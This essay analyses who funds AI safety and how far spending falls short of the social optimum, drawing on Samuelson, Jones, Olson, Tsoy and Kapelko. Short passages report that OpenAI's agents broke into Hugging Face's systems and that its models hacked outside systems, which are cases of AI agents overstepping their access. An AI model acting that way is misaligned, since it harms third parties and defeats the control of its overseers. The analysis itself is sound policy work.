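Developers pay for most of the testing of their own models, and governments pay for additional, independent testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call.

The writer Alex Goryachev describes a voluntary federal framework in the United States under which developers may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. A classified process determines which models are powerful enough for the framework to cover.

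Companies pay for most of the security against theft by foreign states. Those that join the federal framework accept requirements on cybersecurity and on threats from their own staff in return for protection of their intellectual property. Amodei thinks developers should meet strong security standards and work with the government against the most capable attackers. Governments pay for some of the research. Sims reports that Britain put an initial £8.22 million into a Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include British intelligence agencies, and invited companies to add funding.

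Alignment research has the most mixed funding. Developers pay for their own, and the AI Security Institute runs a fund, the Alignment Project, for researchers elsewhere. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and Canadian and Australian public bodies also support the project. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that a separate £5 million programme offers grants of up to £200,000 for research on topics such as misuse and human oversight.

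The victim of an incident is the first to pay for the response, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Government provision is still at an early stage in the United States, where a House committee approved a bill in June for a voluntary federal programme to track flaws in AI systems.

### What each side said in 2026

OpenAI leaves the pace of AI to democratic governments, and said in June that these governments also "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

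In his June essay, Amodei was more specific about what each side should do. He asked the government to require outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or government-authorised private organisations could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Companies would have to protect their model weights, test their own defences and report serious incidents promptly.

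In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. They accepted in their letter that no company or country would slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the reply of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." By then, Amodei and Hassabis had both proposed bodies to review models before release.

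The White House handed responsibility for AI safety back to the companies. When Trump and six companies signed the September accord, he praised their "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the controls are voluntary.

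### Free-riding or something else

These statements look like mutual free-riding, in which each side could do more but leaves the cost to the other. But a government might also hold back because it lacks the means, opposes regulation on principle, or fears that companies will write the rules for their own benefit.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for governments' low spending on AI safety. In July the US government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), 500 times what Congress gave CAISI. Britain's main research funder will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years (UK government, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*). That averages £400 million a year, about six times the AI Security Institute's £66 million.

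Lack of expertise is a more convincing reason for governments to leave safety costs to developers. Amodei accepts the old objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew the proposal because the right number wasn't clear yet. But the British institute's technology chief used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its research leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments can evidently hire many of the experts they need if they are willing to pay, so the United States is short of experts partly because it hasn't paid for them.

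Developers are largely right that only governments can set a common pace, because no company can bind its rivals or negotiate with China. But that doesn't excuse a company for neglecting its own precautions. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives could have acted on those warnings without a new law.

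Trump's hostility to regulation partly explains the American government's conduct, but Washington relied on voluntary action before he returned to office. The Biden White House wrote in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe", and welcomed voluntary commitments as a first step. Biden's administration also founded the institute that became CAISI, so the two presidents' policies differed, but both left most of the cost of safety with the companies.

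Fear of regulatory capture explains officials' behaviour least well. On 4 August the White House met the largest developers to end confusion over the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish those rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Officials who feared capture would more likely have published the rules and paid for independent testers, to depend less on what the companies told them.

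Developers may also be cautious about handing power to the state partly because they fear it could be misused. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants any power to block models to include safeguards against political favouritism.

The argument that governments and developers are free-riding on each other is therefore strongest where one side could act alone without giving up much, as with CAISI's budget or OpenAI's response to its own staff. It is weaker for pacing AI development, where each side needs the other.

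Some companies have also taken on part of the burden of safety voluntarily. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the British fund, saying the work "complements" its internal alignment research. If so, the money added to OpenAI's existing work instead of replacing it. But the contribution is about one four-thousandth of the $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise from investors in September, so it hardly tests the company's willingness to pay.

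## How far safety effort falls short of the social optimum

OpenAI's £5.6 million is tiny compared with what the company spends on building AI, but whether it is too little depends on how much safety effort would be best for society as a whole.

### Samuelson's condition

Someone buying bread compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to them alone. The American economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a public good needs a different rule, because everyone benefits from the same unit. The amount is optimal when the marginal benefits to all n people, added together, equal the marginal cost:

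B₁′(G) + B₂′(G) + … + Bₙ′(G) = C′(G)

Bᵢ′(G) is what one more unit is worth to person i, and C′(G) is what that unit costs. The five actors in the earlier example would have met this condition at 100 units, but they stopped at 50.

For a catastrophe, the condition means that society should keep spending as long as another dollar lowers the probability enough that

(fall in probability) × (loss to everyone) > $1.

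Estimating the shortfall requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how much people would lose in one, and how far additional spending would lower the risk. The effect of additional spending depends on current spending, since the first billion dollars probably achieves more than the hundredth. Experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, and they know even less about the effect of spending because nobody can count the catastrophes that safety work has prevented.

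### What removing a 1% risk is worth

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, slightly more than annual US GDP. Spread over a decade, it would be about 11% of GDP a year.

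This calculation leaves out future generations. It also leaves out everyone outside the United States, whom Samuelson's condition would include. If other countries valued lives in proportion to their incomes, the worldwide figure would be about four times as large. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even if it ignores future generations.

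Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. This holds even for risk estimates near the bottom of the range among AI experts. But both this figure and the $34 trillion are the value of complete protection, which nobody knows how to achieve.

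### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones adds the missing part, an assumption about how well spending works. A typical person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest. If humanity survives the dangerous period, the person enjoys a future worth V. The best x maximises

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)]βV,

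where u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction and β is a discount for the future. Everyone raises spending together in this model, so the answer is what people would choose as a group if nobody could free-ride.

Jones assumes that part of the risk cannot be removed and that each additional year's worth of GDP spent on safety reduces the rest by a constant proportion. In the baseline case, the probability of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and half of that risk is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years, and people spend the same share of GDP each year until then.

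The table gives the best share in the baseline case and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
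| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A future generation as large as today's population counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

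### A problem with the cost side

These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause seems to be that the formula includes the safety bought by ten years of spending but the consumption given up in only one. Including all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% share is then best for an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% share for a risk of 5%, the median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. For a risk of 1%, the best share falls to zero, as it would in most of the simulations.

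A result from computer security supports this correction. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best security budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The limit also holds for the type of curve Jones uses, if the expected loss includes only the part that spending could remove. With a 1% risk, that part is $17 trillion, so the best budget is at most about $6.3 trillion, or 2% of GDP a year for a decade.

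Finding that optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk isn't a strong argument against spending, though, because it depends on a guess about how effective safety work is. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. If the United States spent that much every year for a decade, it would break even by lowering the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. That would require safety work to be about three times as effective as Jones assumes, which is quite possible for the first trillion dollars, since his curve has to cover tens of trillions.

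### Would a society really pay this much?

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares Jones's figures with what the United States spends on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also kill everyone. Chevalier estimates that the country spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of a strike that would wipe out its population by roughly 1 in 80,000 over ten years. That spending is worthwhile if an American life is worth at least about $750,000, which is less than a tenth of the official value.

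Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Free-riding is another possible explanation, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country and most contribute almost nothing.

If free-riding explains the low asteroid budget, that budget can't be used to estimate the optimum. A country that ignores the benefit to foreigners will spend too little, and its spending will imply a lower value per life than its own citizens hold. But Chevalier's calculation counts only American lives, so ignoring foreigners can't explain the whole gap between $750,000 and $10 million. Americans also seem to spend less on protection from asteroids than their own interest would justify.

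Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* offers climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing and limiting it. The trends and likely damage are clearer for climate change than for AI, which makes it easier to know which measures to fund.

### A developer's share of the loss

Another way to estimate the shortfall is to compare what a developer would lose in a catastrophe with what everyone would lose. This doesn't require knowing how likely the catastrophe is, because the same probability multiplies both losses.

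If each life is valued at $10 million, human extinction would cost Americans alone about $3,400 trillion. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in September, its shareholders would bear about 1/2,400 of that loss, or roughly 1/10,000 if the rest of the world's losses are included. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, their share was at most about a seventh.

With the logarithmic benefits of the five-actor example, a developer with 1/2,400 of the total stake would supply 1/2,400 of the best amount. It would supply a much larger fraction if, for example, a catastrophe had a 10% probability and each $10 billion of safety work halved that probability. OpenAI would then gain from spending up to about $33 billion, while the best total for Americans would be about $145 billion. The company would supply almost a quarter of the optimum, despite bearing the same 1/2,400 of the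 loss, because most of the risk reduction comes before further spending stops benefiting it.

Reputation and liability increase the share of an accident's harm that the developer bears, as long as customers and courts survive the accident. A company whose model caused a blackout could lose sales worth more than the damage, so it might spend too much on preventing such accidents. Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what it owns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would fully cover damages of $100 billion but only about 1.3% of a $10 trillion loss. Extinction would leave no customers or courts to penalize the developer, although the prospect of it can still worry investors and staff.

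Developers would still move too fast even if they bore the whole loss from a catastrophe, because they also compete for commercial leadership. Gan measures the gap in catastrophe probability between companies that race and companies that follow a common rule. If racing leads to a catastrophe with 75% probability, competition for commercial leadership explains about 65% of the gap, and the harm that companies do not bear explains the rest. If the probability is 25%, competition explains 44%. These shares are averages, because the two causes reinforce each other and the split depends on which one Gan removes first.

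### What people spend now

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending, but foundation donations are the easiest part to count. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists donations that add up to about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an early estimate that put all AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million.

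The 2026 figure is rough. Some donors pass money to others on the list, so a few grants appear twice, and several entries are guesses. For example, the bulletin projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said the foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, but did not say how much of that would go to safety.

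The British, American and Canadian safety institutes together have budgets of about $100 million a year, not counting Britain's extra £120 million. Individual public grants are often small. Four Canadian alignment projects, for example, will each receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

Developers probably spend more on safety than the institutes, but they don't report this spending separately. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. The estimate comes from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It probably misses many company employees who work on safety only part of the time, and one commenter thought it might be too low by 50–100%.

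| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Foundations, 2025 | $0.5 billion |
| Foundations, 2026 (expected) | $1.8 billion |
| British, American and Canadian institutes, per year | $0.1 billion |
| Developers' own safety spending | No published total |
| Full-time safety workers, 2025 | 1,100 |
| Investment in AI infrastructure and models, 2026 | $769 billion |

The last figure, from the Times of Oman's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to $769bn in 2026* (2026), is mostly spending by the big technology companies on data centres and chips. It is about 400 times what the foundations and the three institutes spend on safety. Even if developers spent ten times as much on safety as the foundations do, total safety spending would be about $20 billion, less than 3% of that investment.

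### Why that ratio doesn't measure the shortfall

Building more data centres to serve customers would change the ratio, even if the danger and the value of more safety work stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier developers. Much of the $769 billion therefore has little to do with the systems that worry people most. Samuelson's condition compares the next dollar's benefit with its cost, so the optimum could be 1% of capital spending or 50%.

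Another $1 billion of safety work would break even for Americans if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near 1%. But this calculation doesn't show that a particular programme would achieve it, and a badly chosen one may not reduce the risk at all.

Deciding what counts as safety work is also difficult. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to sort companies' publications by title, and found that the results partly depend on where a company posts its work. OpenAI and Anthropic put selected posts on their websites, while Google DeepMind keeps a fuller index of papers. Counting papers also doesn't measure what the research cost. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk affect how AI develops, so safety spending is hard to separate from the choice of how fast to develop AI.

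Budgets also leave out restraint. Anthropic's six-week delay was safety effort that may have cost the company more than many research grants are worth, but the totals above don't include it.

### Scarce people and delayed benefits

The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year, while the foundations expect to more than triple their giving in 2026, so some of the extra money may raise salaries rather than produce more research. But higher pay and training grants also attract new people, so the shortage of researchers limits how fast spending should grow more than how large it should eventually become.

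Developers could also devote more computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models 18 months in which AI increasingly takes over AI research. It assumes that a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Customers lose about two months' worth of service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates.

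Slowing capability research also delays whatever good the technology would do. In an earlier model, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer was 33% under one standard assumption about the value of extra wealth, but 2% or less if that value falls faster as people get richer. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk under the second assumption would rise to about 25%.

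About three million Americans die each year. If AI could halve that number, delaying it by a year would lead to 1.5 million more deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.44% chance of AI killing every American. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered that chance by more than 0.44 percentage points. This comparison probably overstates the harm of waiting, because most people who die in a normal year are old, while extinction would also kill the young and prevent future generations. But the harm is still serious for anyone who expects AI to transform medicine soon.

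### How low the optimum could be

Some economists and AI researchers think the worried experts exaggerate. Lashkari's slides quote Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who objected that the questions in the survey behind many risk estimates are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Respondents may also struggle to judge small probabilities.

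If the risk is only 0.01%, a hundredth of Jones's baseline, and half of it is removable, the most worth spending to protect Americans under Gordon and Loeb's limit is about $63 billion, or $6 billion a year for a decade. That is three times what the foundations and the three institutes spend, though it may be less than total spending when developers' own safety work is included. If a life is worth only the $750,000 implied by the asteroid budget, the limit falls to about $0.5 billion a year, less than the foundations alone spend. With a 5% risk and the official value of a life, the limit is about $3 trillion a year.

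## Private rewards for safety effort

Donations are unlikely to reach sums like these, but companies may do more safety work if it also earns them something. Olson used a similar idea to explain why American workers, farmers and doctors all had powerful lobbies even though, under his theory, members of latent groups like these have no reason to pay for one.

Under Olson's by-product theory, large groups get their lobbies from organisations that also serve another purpose. Labour unions can often make membership a condition of a job. Farm organisations recruit through cooperatives, and professional associations offer some services only to members. Members join for these reasons, and part of what they pay goes to lobbying. If a service costs an association $60 to provide and is worth $100 to a member, the association can charge up to $40 above cost to fund its lobby.

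A rival that does no lobbying could sell the same service for $60. Olson accepted that perfect competition would leave nothing for the lobby, and Pecorino (2001) takes up this objection in *Can by-product lobbying firms compete?* In a later paper, *Monopolistic Competition and Public Good Provision with By-Product Firms*, Pecorino models competition between by-product firms, which spend their profits on a public good, and ordinary firms selling similar but not identical products. If the number of by-product firms grows with the size of society, the supply of the public good grows without limit.

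AI assistants seem to differ enough from one another for a developer to earn a surplus that it could spend on safety. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Only 7% used Claude as their main assistant, but 33% of those who used AI for coding mostly used Claude for it. The surplus alone doesn't give the developer a reason to spend it on safety, but customers, recruits, insurers or investors could.

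### Customers

Customers reward what they notice while using a product. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who used a model more inclined to flatter and agree with them found it slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The effect is small, but it gives developers no commercial reason to make their models more sycophantic.

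Trust seems to win fewer customers than expected. Zou found that 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of all users. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but people who already trust a company are also more likely to try its product.

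Users' choices between hypothetical plans suggest that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reading their conversations. A company can limit this privacy to customers who pay for it, whereas a lower risk of catastrophe also benefits people who buy from careless developers.

Customers may reward a company for conduct they admire. In February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude then became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that more than a million people a day signed up the following week, by Anthropic's count. It also reports that Anthropic lost big partnerships with defence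 contractors.

The dispute was only one cause of Claude's rise in the App Store. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* notes that Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. 9to5Mac describes its time at the top as brief, and Zou's 7% figure comes from about three months later. The customers were also responding to a public quarrel about surveillance and weapons, whereas better protection of model weights would have drawn little news coverage.

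### Recruits and the "race to the top"

Recruits can learn more about how a company behaves than customers can, because they meet its staff and often know people who work there. They are also scarce, so their preferences matter. Amodei's "race to the top" relies mainly on recruits.

When a responsible practice draws new recruits to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says this gets those companies interested "almost without fail". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

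Suppose a practice costs $15 million a year, and 100 researchers would each accept $200,000 less a year to work for a company that follows it. The first company to adopt it saves $20 million in pay, for a net gain of $5 million. Once its rivals adopt the practice too, the first company loses its advantage in recruiting. The practice can still last, because a company that dropped it would save $15 million but add $20 million to its payroll.

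This mechanism has limits. In the same example, a company would need 5,000 such researchers to offset a delay that cost $1 billion. That is more than four times the estimated number of people working full-time on AI safety in 2025.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion because it helps to justify Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, so it's hard to tell whether those companies changed their conduct or only their recruitment pitch. However, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed the July statement on pacing, which suggests that many of them care about more than pay.

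### Insurers and investors

An insurer rewards whatever reduces the claims it expects to pay, and it can require an inspection before selling a policy. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and better safeguards cut the yearly chance of an accident that leads to a full payout from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected costs fall by $5 million a year, so it can't offer a discount much larger than that. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, the same safeguards are worth $50 billion a year to society.

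Insurers can also decline to cover a risk they don't understand. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If insurers exclude these claims, they can't offer companies lower premiums for reducing the risk.

Investors reward safety effort if they expect it to protect profits, and they judge it mostly from what companies disclose. The rise in Anthropic's shares after its November announcement is weak evidence of this, because it may have had other causes.

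Investors who own shares in many companies have a stronger reason to want caution. The safety measure described earlier would cost a developer $30 billion and make a $10 trillion catastrophe one percentage point less likely. The developer's other shareholders may reject it, but a pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, could gain from it. If half the damage would fall on listed companies, the fund would pay $0.3 billion through its share of the developer and avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion across all its shares. But a fund with 1% of the votes can't impose the measure, and if it spends money persuading other shareholders, every other diversified fund benefits for free.

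### Why a good record says little about rare disasters

One objection to relying on private rewards is that they favour safety that people can see. A user soon notices a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a developer can be reckless for years without causing a catastrophe.

Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The careless developer has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careful developer has a 95% chance. If a customer initially thought a company was equally likely to be careless or careful, ten years without a catastrophe would raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful to only 51%.

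Rewards for visible safety could make the problem worse by drawing researchers away from work that nobody outside the company can judge. The two kinds of work partly overlap, since methods for making a model follow instructions reliably may also help keep a more capable model under control. Outside evaluators could make more of a company's safety effort visible, but customers and investors would reward the company only if they cared about the findings.

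### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Many businesses build products on a model they rent from a developer, and these businesses have a direct interest in its safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider and several competing firms that use its model. An example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the firms make their decisions in this order:

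1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee. The two sides divide the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, taking the other firms' fees as given.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Only the firms that use the model lose money when it makes a mistake. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because these firms will pay more for a safer model.

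If the provider trains the model on n examples, each firm adds

k = k* − n^ρ

examples of its own, or none if this is negative. Here k* is the level of safety the firm wants, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's work. Like the five actors, each firm tops up what others supply, so it cuts its own effort as the provider does more.

Suppose 100 firms each want a level of 100, ρ is 0.5, and an example costs the same whoever adds it. The firms pay a subscription and have the same bargaining power as the provider.

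| | Provider's examples | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider chooses for itself | 625 | 25 | 75 | 8,125 |
| Lowest total cost | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 7,500 |

At 625 examples, one more from the provider would save the firms two in total. The provider stops there because bargaining gives it only half of that saving. It also pays for the training before negotiating fees, so the firms don't have to reimburse it. The 100 firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains alone and would rather leave the extra payment to the others. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

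The firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. A safer firm has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. With five firms, moderately similar products and accident costs that halve when safety training doubles, joint profit would be highest at about 65% of the training the firms choose. The extra safety may still be worthwhile, because joint profit leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for.

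However, competition also reduces firms' profits, and in some cases they invest less in safety as a result. Competition among providers lowers their fees but doesn't change safety investment, as long as switching providers is costly.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. This matters because all the rewards for safety in the model stem from losses to the firms that use the AI. If an AI helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would have no connection to a travel agency that rented the same AI, so the agency would have little reason to pay to prevent the release.

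### An intermediary that funds alignment research

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes something close to Olson's by-product theory. An intermediary would find AI laboratories that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research results, arrange the deal, and spend its fees on alignment research. Joining would be voluntary, so three conditions have to hold:

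- The fee is lower than the cost of arranging the deal without the intermediary.
- The fee is lower than the laboratories' total gain from sharing.
- Laboratories that have met through the intermediary lose more by being excluded from future deals than they save by avoiding a fee.

Cooperation would also speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore wants the fee to equal the extra damage expected from each deal. This is a Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others. The formula is

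fee = λe^(−λτ) × [2(k − 1)/μ] × D,

where λ is the speed at which safety researchers learn, τ is the time they have before deployment, k − 1 is the proportion by which sharing raises the laboratories' value, μ is the yearly growth of that value, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. The part in square brackets is how much sooner deployment comes, and the part before it is the risk added per year of lost time.

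Suppose two laboratories are worth $1 trillion each and sharing would raise their value by 1%, a total gain of $20 billion. Arranging the deal themselves would cost $25 billion. If λ is 0.2 a year, the system would have had an 80% chance of being aligned, and μ is 50%, the deal brings deployment forward by about two weeks and adds 0.16 percentage points to the risk. If D is $10 trillion, the fee is $16 billion, so the first two conditions hold and each laboratory keeps $2 billion. Avoiding the next fee would save each laboratory $8 billion once but cost it $2 billion in every later round. With one deal per round, the third condition holds if the discount factor is above 0.8.

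Kapelko expects large laboratories to meet these conditions easily. But the fee rises with the size of the catastrophe (D), while the gain from sharing does not. In this example, no laboratory would join if D were above $12.5 trillion. If D were $3,400 trillion, the value given earlier for all American lives, the fee would be about $5.4 trillion. Such deals would do more harm than good, but without them the intermediary would have no money for research. A lower fee would bring in money by allowing deals whose fees don't cover the risk they add.

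If enough deals went ahead, alignment research would speed up. Kapelko proves that this would eventually remove the situation in Tan's model where players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose from it. Progress would be slow at first, and if little safety research was under way at the start, doubling the number of deals would shorten the wait by only about 29%.

The scheme can fail if the research it funds also advances capabilities, because the money then speeds up both sides of a race between safety research and the leading laboratory. A large enough fund still lets safety research win if the share of funded research that advances capabilities is below a critical level, but no amount of money is enough above it. That critical level is lower when deployment is near or when much safety work remains.

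In a stricter version of the model, which tracks how safety knowledge builds up over time, any leakage into capabilities makes a very large fund counterproductive. At that scale, quadrupling the fund halves the time that safety research needs but cuts the time until the leader deploys by about three quarters.

Kapelko's remedy is to fund only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capabilities. Kapelko admits that researchers have no agreed way to apply such a test to interpretability, but argues that even a rough test would be an improvement because foundations and governments don't currently filter their grants this way. However, those funders don't also arrange deals that help the laboratories move faster.

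## Government incentives that reward safety contributions

Customers, recruits and insurers reward only the safety work that matters to them. A government can pay for the rest because it can tax everyone who benefits. It can also penalise developers that neglect safety.

In the five-actor example, actor 1 stops at 50 units because another unit would cost it 1 and be worth less than that to it. If the government pays half the cost of each unit, actor 1 continues until another unit is worth only 0.50 to it, which happens at 100 units (50/0.50). This is the best total for the group. Actor 1 still spends 50, and taxpayers spend the other 50.

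If the five actors pay this tax in proportion to their stakes, all of them gain. Actor 1 pays 25 in tax and receives extra safety worth about 35 to it, while actor 2 pays 15 for extra safety worth about 21. When they split the 100 units themselves in proportion to their stakes, everyone except actor 1 lost. The others do better under the subsidy because actor 1 now bears 75 of the total cost, including its taxes.

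A subsidy also avoids the crowding out that occurs when a government does a fixed amount of safety work itself, because the subsidy makes each additional unit of that work cheaper for the developer.

The best subsidy rate is 1 minus the contributor's share of the total stake. Actor 1 holds half the total stake, so its rate is 50%. Five actors with equal stakes would each need a subsidy of 80%. A developer that bears 1/2,400 of the loss, like OpenAI in the earlier calculation, would need more than 99.9%, so the government would pay for almost all of the safety work.

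### Paying only for effort that someone can check

A subsidy also rewards safety-washing. If actor 1 relabels 40 units of capability research as safety work, it collects a subsidy of 20 for work it would have done anyway.

Suppose auditors check 10% of claims. A false claim for one unit earns 0.50 if they miss it, so it earns 0.45 on average before any fine. To deter false claims, the fine for each one they catch must exceed 4.50, or nine times the subsidy. If auditors check half of all claims, a fine of just over 0.50 is enough, but the government must pay for five times as many audits.

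Taxpayers pay for these checks unless the government charges the developers. New York's new AI law funds its oversight office through charges on large developers, which could make the office reluctant to lose the companies that pay for it.

### Seven kinds of incentive

| Instrument | What triggers it | What is at stake for the developer | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or tax credit | Spending on approved safety work | Part of the cost | Relabel capability research as safety work |
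| Public procurement | Meeting a safety standard in a government contract | Government sales | Meet the standard only in the version the government buys |
| Compute access | A promise to do safety research | Free or cheap computing power | Move its own computing power from safety to capabilities |
| Liability | Harm that a court traces to the developer | Damages | Hold too few assets to pay |
| Safe harbour | Following a recognised standard | Protection from some lawsuits or fines | Lobby for an easy standard |
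| Licence | Passing a test before training or release | Permission to go ahead | Train the model to pass the test |
| Windfall clause | Profits above an agreed level | A share of those profits | Move profits to another company |

Procurement can also work against safety, as when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to loosen safeguards.

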